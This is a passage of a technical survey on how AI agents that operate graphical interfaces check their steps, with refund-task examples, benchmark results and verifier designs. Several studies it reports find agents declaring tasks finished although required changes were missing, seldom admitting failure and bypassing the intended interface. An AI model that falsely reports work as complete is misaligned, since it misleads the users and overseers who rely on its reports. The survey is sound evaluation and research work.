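# Reliability of AI agents that operate graphical interfaces: checking each step, recovering locally and recognising blocked states

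## How an AI agent operates a screen, and why small errors add up

GUI agents, or computer-use agents, are programs in which a large language model reads a graphical user interface and operates it by clicking, typing and scrolling. Much office work goes through software that outside programs can operate only through its screen, such as many government portals and old accounts packages. Commercial systems such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex now take on this work, alongside writing code and managing files.

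A single click seldom goes wrong, but a long task takes hundreds of clicks, and one error can spoil the result. Researchers have pursued three remedies: checking whether each step worked, repairing a failure where it happened instead of replanning the whole task, and recognising when there is no safe way forward. How much each remedy helps depends on how the agent interacts with the screen.

### Observing, planning, grounding, acting

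A GUI agent consists of a model, which does the reasoning, and a harness, the software that takes screenshots, carries out actions, keeps the history and enforces rules. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, distinguishes both from the workspace, meaning the files, applications and records that the agent's actions change. Other people and outside events also change the workspace, sometimes while the agent is working in it.

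The model and the harness run in a loop. The harness captures the screen, and the model compares the capture with the task and picks the next action. The model must then locate the action's target, such as "the Submit button", on the screen, which researchers call grounding. The harness performs the click or keystroke and captures the screen again. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or when the budget runs out. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) builds and studies an agent in which a planner first writes a list of milestones and an executor then repeats the loop for up to 100 steps.

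Grounding can fail even when the reasoning is sound. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a hotel-booking page with a promotional pop-up that keeps moving. The model aimed correctly at the close button shown in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the click arrived.

### What the screen shows and what it hides

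Agents can receive the screen as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. A screenshot shows what a person would see, and the model has to estimate coordinates from it. The accessibility tree is a structured list of controls that the operating system provides for screen readers. It gives each control's role, name, state and usually its position, for instance "button, Submit, enabled". Web pages have a similar structure, the document object model, which holds every element of the page.

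With a tree, grounding means looking up an entry. But the tree's quality depends on how well the developer labelled the controls. An unlabelled button has an entry with no name, a control that the program paints as an image may be missing, and an element can be in the tree while a dialog covers it on the screen. A screenshot shows the dialog but leaves out whatever lies below the edge of the window. Many agents use both. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models that work without the tree in a separate table, and all the models in *OSWorld 2.0* worked from screenshots.

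Neither form shows everything that matters. A file may have unsaved changes, a server may hold a record that the page has not yet loaded, a session may be about to expire. All of this is hidden state: it affects later results and does not appear on the screen. Write $v_t$ for the visible part of the situation at step $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden part, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for what the agent observes. Then

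$$o_t = O(v_t), \qquad (v_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) = T(v_t, h_t, a_t).$$

The observation depends on the visible part alone, while the effect of an action depends on both. So two situations can look identical and respond differently to the same click. Decision theorists call this acting under partial observation. The agent's only remedy is to infer the hidden part from its history or to go and look somewhere else, say by opening the ledger. (The formula leaves out outside events, which can change either part between one screenshot and the next.)

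### A refund of 120.00

Suppose an agent has to enter a refund of 120.00 for a customer in a web-based accounts system. It might plan to find the customer, open the invoice, fill in the refund form, submit it and confirm that the refund appears in the ledger. Each of these is a subgoal, an intermediate condition that usually takes several steps to reach. For example, to enter "120.00" in the Amount field, the agent has to click the field, clear it and type.

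When something goes wrong, the agent may use full re-planning, in which it discards the rest of its plan and makes a new one for the whole task from the current state. This leaves any half-filled form and anything the server has already recorded unchanged. A restart resets the environment and begins the task again. Restarting is easy on a test machine because the experimenter can load a saved copy of the whole system. A live accounts system has no such copy, so closing the browser does not reverse a refund that has already gone through.

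Four things can go wrong with this refund, and they differ in kind.

- The page responds late. The agent clicks "New refund", the harness captures the screen too early, and the screenshot still shows the old page. The click worked, but nothing in the picture shows it.
- The amount lands in the wrong field. "120.00" now stands under Invoice number, in plain view of any model that looks.
- Submit times out. The page shows an error, and the server may or may not have recorded the refund before the connection dropped. The screen is the same in both cases. Clicking Submit again is harmless in one of them and can pay the customer twice in the other.
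- A dialog demands a manager's approval. Every click has worked, but the agent lacks the authority to go on, and no amount of clicking will supply it.

### What agents achieve now

GUI agents are usually tested on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop with ordinary applications such as a browser, an office suite and an image editor. Programs score the outcome by inspecting the state that the agent leaves behind. This is one reason *ChainWorld* (2026) builds on OSWorld, combining its tasks into longer ones. OSWorld-Verified, the corrected release of OSWorld, has 369 tasks according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, or 361 without those that need Google Drive. Human testers scored 72.4%. By 7 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, and Intelligence-Indeed Agent, the best system on Yutori's full board, had scored 90.2%.

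Those tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes and an agent roughly 30 steps. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test longer work. It has 108 workflows with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on each. In one workflow, which resembles the refund, the agent files an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. It has to read the policy document, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, match it to bank charges and find employee details in a previous report. Midway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain.

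OSWorld 2.0 gives two scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and Epoch AI notes that the benchmark gives them different weights. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies, while full completion counts only the tasks in which it satisfies every checkpoint. The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at a cost of about 72 dollars per task. It could send several actions before looking at the screen again. When it had to look at the screen after every action, it fully completed 18.5%, or about two fewer tasks out of 108.

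Scores have risen quickly since, as the leaderboard that Steel.dev maintains shows:

| Model | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Official settings, June 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | Offline subset |
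| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

The conditions differ too much for a strict ranking, and a partial score of 70% is not comparable to the original 20.6%. Speed has also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 and scored lower.

At the end of November 2026, Steel.dev listed no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon, but broader tests cover some of them. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on a business automation test. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

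All OSWorld 2.0 scores measure how well agents get work done on a computer, which is broader than operating the screen, because agents do not always use the interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, direct calls to servers and file operations. Steelman Labs, which is building a rival kind of agent, argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that agents bypassed most of the tasks instead of solving them as intended. The benchmark's own audit of two models found a lower figure, with agents bypassing the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

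### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs them, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 98% per step, a 50-step task succeeds with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, so the agent fails at nearly two in three such tasks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
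| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |

An agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step to have an even chance of completing 318 steps. The table also gives a rough estimate of how much repair would help. If the agent caught and corrected half of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall from 2% to 1% per step, and success over 50 steps would rise from 36% to 61%. This estimate assumes that the checks are always right, but they are sometimes wrong.

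The formula correctly predicts that real agents complete fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, but it is too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which at roughly 30 steps per task corresponds to a success rate of about 99.4% per step. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model averaged 190 steps per task when it looked at the screen after every action. The formula predicts 32% full completion at that length, but the actual figure was 18.5%. The gap is unsurprising, since the longer tasks are also harder in other ways.

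The weakest of the assumptions is that steps fail independently, because errors carry forward into later steps. In a purchase-order task in *OSWorld 2.0*, team chat messages sent after the agent has started work replace one rule and revise the spending limit and the choice of vendors. Agents kept following the old rule. Once an early decision was part of the plan, they often kept to it despite later evidence. After a mistake like that, every later click can land where the agent intended and the order can still be wrong.

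Successes and failures also cluster by task. Opus 4.8 satisfied 54.8% of the checkpoints on average. If it passed each of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. It completed one in five, so it evidently handles almost every part of some tasks and fails at many points in others. Because of this clustering, the simple formula underestimates how many tasks the agent completes. For example, an agent that makes no errors on half of its 50-step tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half still averages 98% per step, but it completes about 56% of the tasks instead of the 36% given by the formula.

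The number of steps depends partly on how the run goes, so a long run can be a result of trouble as well as a cause of it. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, presumably in part because an agent in difficulty tries things again.

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Compounding errors or harder content in the longer tasks could each produce this decline, and the published figures do not separate the two. Length alone cannot explain the failures, because 44% of the tasks that a skilled person finishes within half an hour were still hard for the agents. The moving pop-up was one of the obstacles in these tasks.

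Agents repair fewer errors than they should, which makes the assumption that errors go unrepaired more realistic. They seldom report that they have failed, and the models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair.

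## What it means for a step to succeed

An agent can repair an error only after noticing it, and whether there is an error to notice depends on what the step was meant to do. "The click worked" can mean at least four different things:

1. **Delivery.** The click or keystroke reached the control that the agent chose.
2. **Expected effect.** The change that the agent named before acting took place.
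3. **Subgoal.** That change brought the current subgoal closer.
4. **Task.** The system now holds everything the user asked for, and the agent has changed nothing it should have left alone.

A step can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Suppose the agent clicks Submit on the refund form and the click lands on the button. If the page is still loading its code, the click may have no effect, and the expected confirmation never appears. Or the agent clicks a search result for J. Martin and a customer page opens as expected, but it belongs to a different J. Martin, so the agent is no closer to finding the customer. The agent can also meet every subgoal in its plan, with 120.00 in the ledger under the right name, and still fail the task because it overwrote the customer's bank details on the way.

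The software around the model often reports that an action has had its intended effect when the action has only been delivered. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source GUI-agent applications by studying bug reports and rerunning tasks. They separately examined Skyvern, a browser agent, and found that the function that performs an action marks it as completed without looking at the page again. Delivery can also fail unnoticed. While the agent UI-TARS-desktop was sending a WhatsApp message, it kept a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. The agent typed the greeting and clicked the send button, but the operating system passed the click to the status window, so the message was never sent. Huawei's openJiuwen harness avoids confusing delivery with effect by using its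 success mark only for delivery and leaving the model to judge the effect (*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, 2026).

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) judges the whole task by the final state of the server. Its 519 tasks use seven imitation websites, including an email service and a shop. Each task lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the agent has to mark five invoice emails as read, marking only four earns partial credit but fails the task. Marking all five and an unrelated message also fails.

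The agents attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once with an obstacle that a competent user could work around, such as a button that ignores a click. They included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In 75% of the classified failures of the six agents that read pages as text, the agent ended the run as finished although a required change was missing. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how GUI agents fail, describes the same problem in single steps, where agents assume that a failed action succeeded or that a form or filter has already changed.

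A task can also be complete even though a step failed. If the agent's click misses but a colleague enters the same refund, the customer gets the right amount. An agent that checks only whether its click worked would then enter the refund a second time. *GUITAR* (2026), which traces failures through a graph of interface states, distinguishes failing to notice a change after an action from misjudging whether the task is complete.

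### Why two outcomes are too few

A checker that can report only success or failure has no correct report to give before the result of a step appears. Suppose the agent has clicked "New refund" and the old page is still on the screen. The agent should wait, but a report of success would make it start typing into a form that is not there, and a report of failure would make it click again.

Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, a system that replays procedures an agent has already carried out, use four labels instead. The planner first writes down what the next screenshot must show if the step works. A verifier, which is another call to a model, then compares the screenshots from before and after the action and picks a label:

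- **Succeeded:** the expected outcome is visible, or other evidence proves it.
- **Progressed:** the outcome is not fully visible yet, but the interface has moved towards it. For example, a Save dialog has opened.
- **Pending:** the operation seems to be settling, and nothing clearly stands in its way.
- **Blocked:** the screen has not changed, the wrong window prevents the next safe step, an error or permission dialog stops progress, or there is direct evidence of failure.

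"Blocked" here describes a single step. The agent may have other ways forward, so a blocked step does not mean the whole task is blocked.

Much of the verifier's prompt is about what counts as evidence. The verifier must not infer success from a Dock icon, the menu bar or an assumption about which field has keyboard focus. After an exact text edit, it must check that the requested text is on the screen and also look for extra or missing characters, leftover old text and signs of unsaved changes. For example, if the agent does not clear the Amount field before typing and the field now reads 5120.00, the step has failed even though "120.00" is on the screen. The verifier can also use evidence from outside the screenshot, such as a record that a download has finished. A separate verifier decides whether the whole task is complete.

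The four labels still leave gaps. When Submit times out, the error page counts as blocked, although the server may have recorded the refund. "Unknown" would be more accurate, and the agent would respond differently, by checking the ledger before doing anything else. Harmful changes also have no label of their own. An amount in the wrong field and a missed click both count as blocked, but only the first leaves something to clean up. Zhao and colleagues tested several other parts of EchoPath individually but not the step verifier, so it is unclear how much the extra labels help.

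### The kinds of failure

Steps fail in at least five ways, which leave different traces on the screen.

| Kind of failure | In the refund task | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The click misses "New refund" | The old page |
| Wrong change | 120.00 lands under Invoice number | A changed page with the error in view |
| Partial change | The Amount field takes only "12" | A changed page that looks nearly right |
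| Late change | The form opens after the screenshot | The old page |
| Hidden change | The server records the refund, but the connection drops before it can confirm | The same error page as if it had recorded nothing |

A missed click and a slow page produce the same screenshot, and the agent can tell them apart only by waiting. When a form submission times out, waiting may never reveal whether it succeeded, because the page will show nothing more.

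Among the applications that Shao and colleagues examined, the agent autoMate scrolls 500 pixels when the model requests 200, which is a wrong change. Clevrr-Computer drops spaces when it types quickly, so only part of the text arrives as intended. The agent framework cua reports a keystroke as successful before the operating system has redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still shows the old state. Eight of the 40 applications had timing faults of this sort. In 119 of the 335 failures, the software did something wrong without an error stopping the run. Because the researchers looked for each known fault in every other application, these counts show how common the faults are in the code, not how often agents run into them.

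The reverse of a hidden change is a false confirmation, where the screen shows a change that the server never made. In 504 of the runs by text-reading agents, Yin and colleagues had the site return a success response while leaving the server's data unchanged. The agents failed 70% of these runs, but they also failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites, so the false response does not explain every failure. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to the shop, received the false success response and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task when the response was genuine.

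### Four hard cases

The natural definition is that a step succeeds if its expected effect occurs. Let $s_t = (v_t, h_t)$ be the situation, with visible part $v_t$ and hidden part $h_t$. The expected effect is a condition $E_t(s_t, s_{t+1})$ on the situation before and after the action, and the step succeeds if this condition holds. A verifier that has only the screenshots $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ must estimate whether the condition holds. How well this definition works depends on how carefully the agent states the effect.

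A step can succeed without changing the screen. When the agent selects a customer number and presses Ctrl+C, the number is copied to the clipboard but the screen looks the same as before. EchoPath's rule that an unchanged screen means "blocked" misclassifies this step unless the harness supplies other evidence. A step's expected effect has to be observable, but not necessarily in the next screenshot. Here, the agent could read the clipboard directly or paste the number and check the result.

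Suppose an agent means to enter 120.00 for invoice 4417 but enters it for invoice 4471. The step has failed, even though the screen has changed and shows the right amount. A verifier can catch the error if the agent wrote down beforehand that "the row for invoice 4417 shows 120.00, and the other rows are as they were", but not if it wrote only "a cell shows 120.00".

**A screen that is still loading.** The expected effect may still appear, so the definition of success needs a deadline, and the step is pending until then. Bytebot, another agent in the collection of Shao and colleagues, opens Firefox and never checks whether it has loaded. Even with a deadline, the page may respond just after the agent gives up, so a step marked "failed" may still take effect.

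A document can look right on screen but be unsaved. Suppose the accounts team also keeps a spreadsheet of refunds. The agent types the new entry and the window shows it correctly, but the file on disk hasn't changed. The typing step succeeded, since its expected effect was text in a cell, but the subgoal of updating the file is unfinished. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through the screen with agents that use typed commands, found several runs like this, in which the agent went through a plausible sequence of operations and declared success without checking the exported file or the saved state.

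The first two cases show that a change on the screen is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Even so, some methods for training and testing agents treat an unchanged screen as the sign of failure.

### Do failed actions leave the screen unchanged?

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, train a phone agent called VeriGUI on the assumption that a failed action usually leaves the screen unchanged. They call this "failure idempotency", but "no-change failures" is a clearer name, because programmers already call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as when someone sets the same field to 120.00 twice.

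The assumption lets training use recorded sessions instead of live apps. Learning on live apps is slow and unstable, and one earlier project needed up to 64 emulated phones running in parallel. Recorded sessions require far fewer resources, but they show only what happened after the action the demonstrator took. The no-change assumption fills this gap by treating the screen as unchanged after any wrong action. Zhang and colleagues can therefore create an example of failure by pairing a screenshot from before an action with a history that includes that action. They also simulate whole tasks this way, showing the next recorded screen after a correct action and the same screen after a wrong one.

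Their evidence from phone apps is weaker than it first appears. They cite *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in phone agents, for the figure that 72.3% of failures were timeouts caused by repeated ineffective actions. But the benchmark's breakdown into five failure modes covers only the 343 failures that were not timeouts. A timeout alone does not show that the screen stopped changing, because an agent can also run out of time opening one useless page after another.

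Zhang and colleagues also point to a metric from *AndroidLab* (2024), a test of Android agents, that is still in use in work such as *Android Coach* (2026). It measures the share of operations after which the screen changed, and it counts the rest as ineffective. This assumes that an unchanged screen means failure, whereas VeriGUI's training needs the converse, that failure means an unchanged screen:

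$$\text{metric: } o_{t+1} = o_t \Rightarrow \text{not } E_t, \qquad \text{training: } \text{not } E_t \Rightarrow o_{t+1} = o_t.$$

Copying to the clipboard is a counterexample to the first, and editing the wrong row is a counterexample to the second.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares phone agents with and without the screen. In more than a quarter of the screen-based failures, the agent repeated an identical action until it ran out of steps. Such repetition probably means that the screen is not changing, but there are exceptions. In a desktop agent that Shao and colleagues studied, taking a screenshot closed the drop-down menu that the agent had just opened. The clicks worked, but the agent never saw the open menu and kept reopening it.

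The frequency of such repetition also depends on how the agent reads the screen. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, action failures made up 57% of the classified failures of screenshot-only agents, and nearly all of these were runs with at least five identical actions in a row. Action failures made up only 7% for agents that read the page as text and selected controls by their labels. No-change failures therefore seem to matter most for agents that have trouble hitting their targets, and will probably make up a smaller share of failures as grounding improves.

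Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out unintended navigation, partial transitions and crashes. In a fifth of the invented failures used for training, the agent taps the wrong element. In a real app this would often open something, but the example shows an unchanged screen. VeriGUI has only two verdicts, SUCCESS and NO_CHANGE, so a screen that has changed in the wrong way gets the label NO_CHANGE.

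They defend the method by noting that the trained models also did better on live apps and websites, where failures are more varied. They suggest that the models learned a general habit of checking. That is possible, but they measured the contribution of each part of the training only in simulation, so ordinary practice on phone tasks could have contributed just as much to the live results.

In the refund example, the assumption works when a click misses "New refund", because the agent should click again. It doesn't cover an amount entered in the wrong field. If the form stays on the screen after a click on Submit, an agent that treats an unchanged screen as proof of failure will click again and may refund the customer twice.

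## Ways of checking a step after it is taken

A missed click, a slow page and a successful copy to the clipboard can all leave the screen unchanged. A check's ability to tell them apart depends on what it reads. A program can compare two screenshots in milliseconds, look up the value of a field or open the saved file. A model can compare the screen before and after the action and judge whether the step worked. These checks require more computation roughly in that order, although reading a file takes little wherever the harness has access to it.

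### Comparing screenshots

The simplest check compares the screenshots from before and after the step. If no pixel differs, nothing visible has changed. This check doesn't require calling a model. Harnesses also compare screenshot hashes to detect loops.

The comparison detects changes but not what they mean. A desktop clock changes by itself, so a harness that checks only whether something changed may accept a missed click because a minute has passed. Ignoring small changes can cause the harness to reject a click that worked. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a click beside the letter "a" in a text, meant only to move the cursor, which is a few pixels wide.

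In the refund task, comparing screenshots can show that a click on "New refund" opened something, but not whether it opened the refund form or a help page.

### Reading the tree

A program can use the accessibility tree or the document object model to read the value of a particular control and confirm, for example, that the Amount field holds "120.00" and not "5120.00".

*SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the tree to check a phone agent that records successful runs and replays them later. Before each replayed step, a program compares the open app and the main elements on the screen with a stored description of what should be there. It grades the mismatch from "none" to "major" (a different app is open). The check doesn't use a model, so the agent can run it at every step. Of 108 attempted replays, 79 finished without returning to full model control, and all of them succeeded.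 The model had to take over in the other 29, and 22 of those succeeded.

The check is less reliable when controls are poorly labelled. SkillDroid finds each control by a weighted mix of features. The most stable feature, an identifier assigned by the developer, was available for only 73% of the stored controls. For the rest, SkillDroid relied on weaker clues such as visible text, control type or position among neighbouring controls. Chen and colleagues also note that a text-only agent misses the meaning of icons, colours and grouping. If a red border around the Amount field is the only sign that the form has rejected the value, the tree may well omit it.

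### Reading the saved file or record

To check hidden state, which neither pictures nor trees show, the verifier has to read the file, database or stored setting itself. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that uses the recorded run, the current interface and the persisted state. Code tools read the persisted state through file reads, database queries or requests to services. The verifier can also build its own small checking program from a series of permitted reads and a condition that the results must meet. For the refund, such a program could read the customer's ledger entries and test that exactly one refund of 120.00 exists for invoice 4417. A second condition could test that the bank details are unchanged.

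Only this kind of check can settle what happened when Submit timed out, but it requires access to the system other than through the screen. An agent without that access can still open the ledger page, which takes a few more steps. Like any screen, that page may be out of date.

Reading the record also can't correct a misunderstanding of the task. In one run of Huawei's openJiuwen harness, the user wanted uppercase text in a document converted to lowercase. The agent converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, then read the saved file and correctly confirmed that the change was there. But the benchmark expected every letter to be in lowercase.

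### How a harness makes outcomes checkable

A model can judge a step only if the harness gives it evidence to judge by. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* describes openJiuwen, which provides such evidence with every click and keystroke.

1. **Aiming.** The model gets a capture of the target window at full resolution and gives its coordinates in the pixels of that capture. The harness adds the window's position on the screen. With a shrunken screenshot, the model would have to rescale every coordinate itself, and a scaling error would put all its clicks off without any warning.
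2. **Delivery.** The harness tries to bring the window to the front. If it fails, it sends no input and returns a failure mark.
3. **Observation.** If delivery succeeds, the harness waits 0.8 seconds, captures the window again and returns the new picture along with a mark for successful delivery.
4. **Inspection.** Once the agent has saved a document, it can read properties such as cell values, fonts and number formats from the file on disk.

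If the agent doesn't name a target window, the harness sends the input without either safeguard.

If the accounts server takes two seconds to open the refund form, a capture taken after 0.8 seconds shows the old page and the model has to look again. A longer wait would catch more late changes, but an agent that takes 100 actions already spends 80 seconds waiting.

The harness also tracks one piece of hidden state, the number of edits in each window since the last save shortcut. After six edits, it reminds the model to save. It doesn't detect saves made through a menu, so some reminders are unnecessary.

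With Claude Opus 5, the whole harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, about ten points more than Anthropic's own agent with the same model. The checks after each action may have contributed little to that lead. When the openJiuwen team removed the marks, the follow-up capture and the test that the window is in front, the agent lost two of 49 tasks in a word processor and an image editor. Neither loss came from a missing check. One was the lowercase task, and in the other the benchmark's own image export failed.

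Removing the checks had a much clearer effect on how often the agent looked at the screen. On the image-editing tasks, it asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. On the word-processor tasks, it asked 196 times instead of 37. So this model verified its steps with or without the checks, and sending it screenshots automatically made that cheaper. Each version was run only once, so a small effect on the score could easily have gone unnoticed.

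### Asking a model to compare before and after

Weaker models are less likely to check their own work, and even a strong model may overlook a small change. Many agents therefore make a separate call to a vision-language model, which uses the two screenshots and the intended action to judge whether the step worked. Researchers call this second model a reflector or a critic. Zhao and colleagues' step verifier for EchoPath works this way and also identifies whatever is blocking the step.

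A critic usually sees the acting model's explanation of what it did and may treat it as evidence. *OS-Themis* (2026), a framework for judging GUI agents, instructs its verifier to use the agent's reasoning only to clarify what the action was for, and to accept only the screenshots as proof. If the screenshots are inconclusive, the verifier must answer "uncertain" and explain what proof is missing. EchoPath's four labels don't include an "unknown" verdict of this kind.

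An ordinary reflector has to do two jobs in one call. It has to find out what changed on a crowded screen and then decide whether that was the right change. Ma and colleagues traced 61 of 223 failed runs to wrong verdicts, and in 43 of the 61 the model had misread what changed. They therefore split the call in two:

- A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel, merges nearby differences into regions and draws a numbered red box around each region. A blue circle marks the place where the agent clicked.
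- The model describes the change in each box and sorts out irrelevant ones, such as a clock ticking. At this stage it knows only the type and position of the action, for instance a click at certain coordinates. It isn't told what the click was for, so that it describes what happened and not what it expected to see.
- A second call gets the cleaned-up screenshots, the descriptions and the intended action, and judges whether the step succeeded.

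They tested the parts separately on OSWorld-Verified with GUI-Owl-32B, a model trained for operating interfaces:

| Version of the check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One call, no boxes | 37.9% |
| One call, with boxes | 38.1% |
| Two calls, no boxes | 42.1% |
| Two calls, with boxes | 44.8% |
| Two calls with boxes, purpose of the action revealed at the start | 43.5% |
| Two calls with boxes, but no screenshots in the second call | 34.3% |

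The boxes alone made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from having the model write down what changed before it judged the step. Hiding the purpose of the action improved the result by about five tasks out of 361, which is weak evidence at best. More strikingly, the judge in the last row, which worked only from written descriptions, did worse than the ordinary single call, so the descriptions evidently leave out a good deal that matters.

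Across four models, the two-call check raised success rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 points on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks. The strongest of the four, Kimi K2.5, gained the most on OSWorld-Verified, going from 52.4% to 59.7%. This is some evidence that better models still benefit from such checks, although systems that score above 90% may not. Tasks on OSWorld-Verified took 15.8% longer and used 14.9% more tokens. These increases would have been larger if the runs hadn't also taken 11.5% fewer steps.

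In Ma and colleagues' own annotation of the GUI-Owl-32B runs, the two-call check was 7.1 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary reflector. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which creates training data for error recovery, uses a critic that is given two consecutive screenshots and the action between them. The critic's verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.6% of 200 sampled steps. At that rate, a critic would give about three wrong verdicts in a 30-step task.

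Good verdicts also help only if the agent can act on them. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains one critic for phones, websites and desktops, and pairs it with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small GUI agent. With the critic, the agent's score on OSWorld rose from 29.2% to 31.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks.

Critics that score recorded runs vary widely in how many tokens they use. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) compares three of them. The one that used the fewest tokens, about 26,000 per run, scored 244 runs an hour. The critic that the paper proposes used 70,000 tokens per run and scored 68 runs an hour. The third used 190,000 tokens per run.

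### Stating the expected effect in advance

A critic that is given only the action must infer what should have followed from it. If the agent first records the result it expects, the critic can compare that with the screen. *Agent-SAMA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) organises these expectations as a finite state machine, which models a system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. Here the states are the screens of a phone app and the actions are taps, swipes and typing.

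The agent builds the machine as it works. For each new screen, a language model writes a description, a prediction of the next screen and two kinds of condition. If the agent takes action $a_i$ on screen $s_i$, the transition is

$$T(s_i, a_i) = (s_{i+1},\ \text{pre}_{i+1},\ \text{post}_i).$$

The postcondition $\text{post}_i$ is what should hold once the step is complete, and the precondition $\text{pre}_{i+1}$ is what must hold before the next state begins. If the agent taps "New refund" on the page for invoice 4417, the postcondition might be that a refund form for that invoice is open, and the precondition might be that an invoice was selected. A reflection module then compares the new screen with the prediction and the conditions, and returns Success, NoChange or Fail. Fail covers unexpected screens and broken conditions, so an amount in the wrong field is labelled Fail, while a missed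 tap is labelled NoChange.

The method is less rigorous than the name "state machine" implies. GPT-4o writes the conditions as sentences and also judges whether they hold. To keep the machine small, the agent reuses an existing state when its description matches that of a new screen. Two visits to the same error page would count as one state, even if the server had recorded a refund before one visit but not the other.

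Without the preconditions and postconditions, success fell from 84% to 72% on one set of 25 tasks and from 80% to 70% on another set of 20, a difference of three tasks and two tasks respectively. On the first set, human raters' scores, which included points for partly completed work, fell by only 3.5 percentage points. The conditions probably help, but the test is too small to show how much.

### VeriGUI: training the agent to check itself

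Agent-SAMA adds its checks around an existing model. Zhang and colleagues instead train the acting model to check its own steps, so VeriGUI needs no separate critic. At each step it produces four things in one response:

- **Thinking:** an analysis of the screen, including a diagnosis if the last action seems to have failed.
- **Verification:** a verdict on the previous step, either SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE.
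- **Action:** the next click, scroll or piece of text.
- **Expectation:** a sentence on how the screen should change as a result.

At each step, the model checks its expectation from the previous step. If it predicts that search results will disappear and a map will open, it begins its next response by looking for the map. The model gets the current screenshot and a written history of earlier steps, but not the previous screenshot. So even when it concludes that nothing has changed, it does so by checking the current screen against its expectation, not by comparing two screenshots.

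In the first of two training stages, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Of these, 70% show a successful step and 30% show an invented failure in which the screen doesn't change. GPT-4o invents the wrong actions in fixed proportions: 30% are taps slightly off target, 25% are the wrong type of action, 20% pick the wrong element, 15% wait when the agent should act, and 10% tap an empty part of the screen. GPT-4o also writes the reasoning and expected effects that the model is trained to produce.

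The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers each example six times, and training favours the answers that score above the average of the six. The score is

$$R = R_{\text{act}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{ver}}.$$

$R_{\text{act}}$ is +1 for the correct next action and −1 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{eff}}$ measures how closely the stated expectation matches a reference text, and it counts only if the action is correct. $R_{\text{ver}}$ scores the verdict on the previous step:

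- +1 if the verdict is right
- −0.5 if the step worked and the model says NO_CHANGE
- −2 if the step failed and the model says SUCCESS

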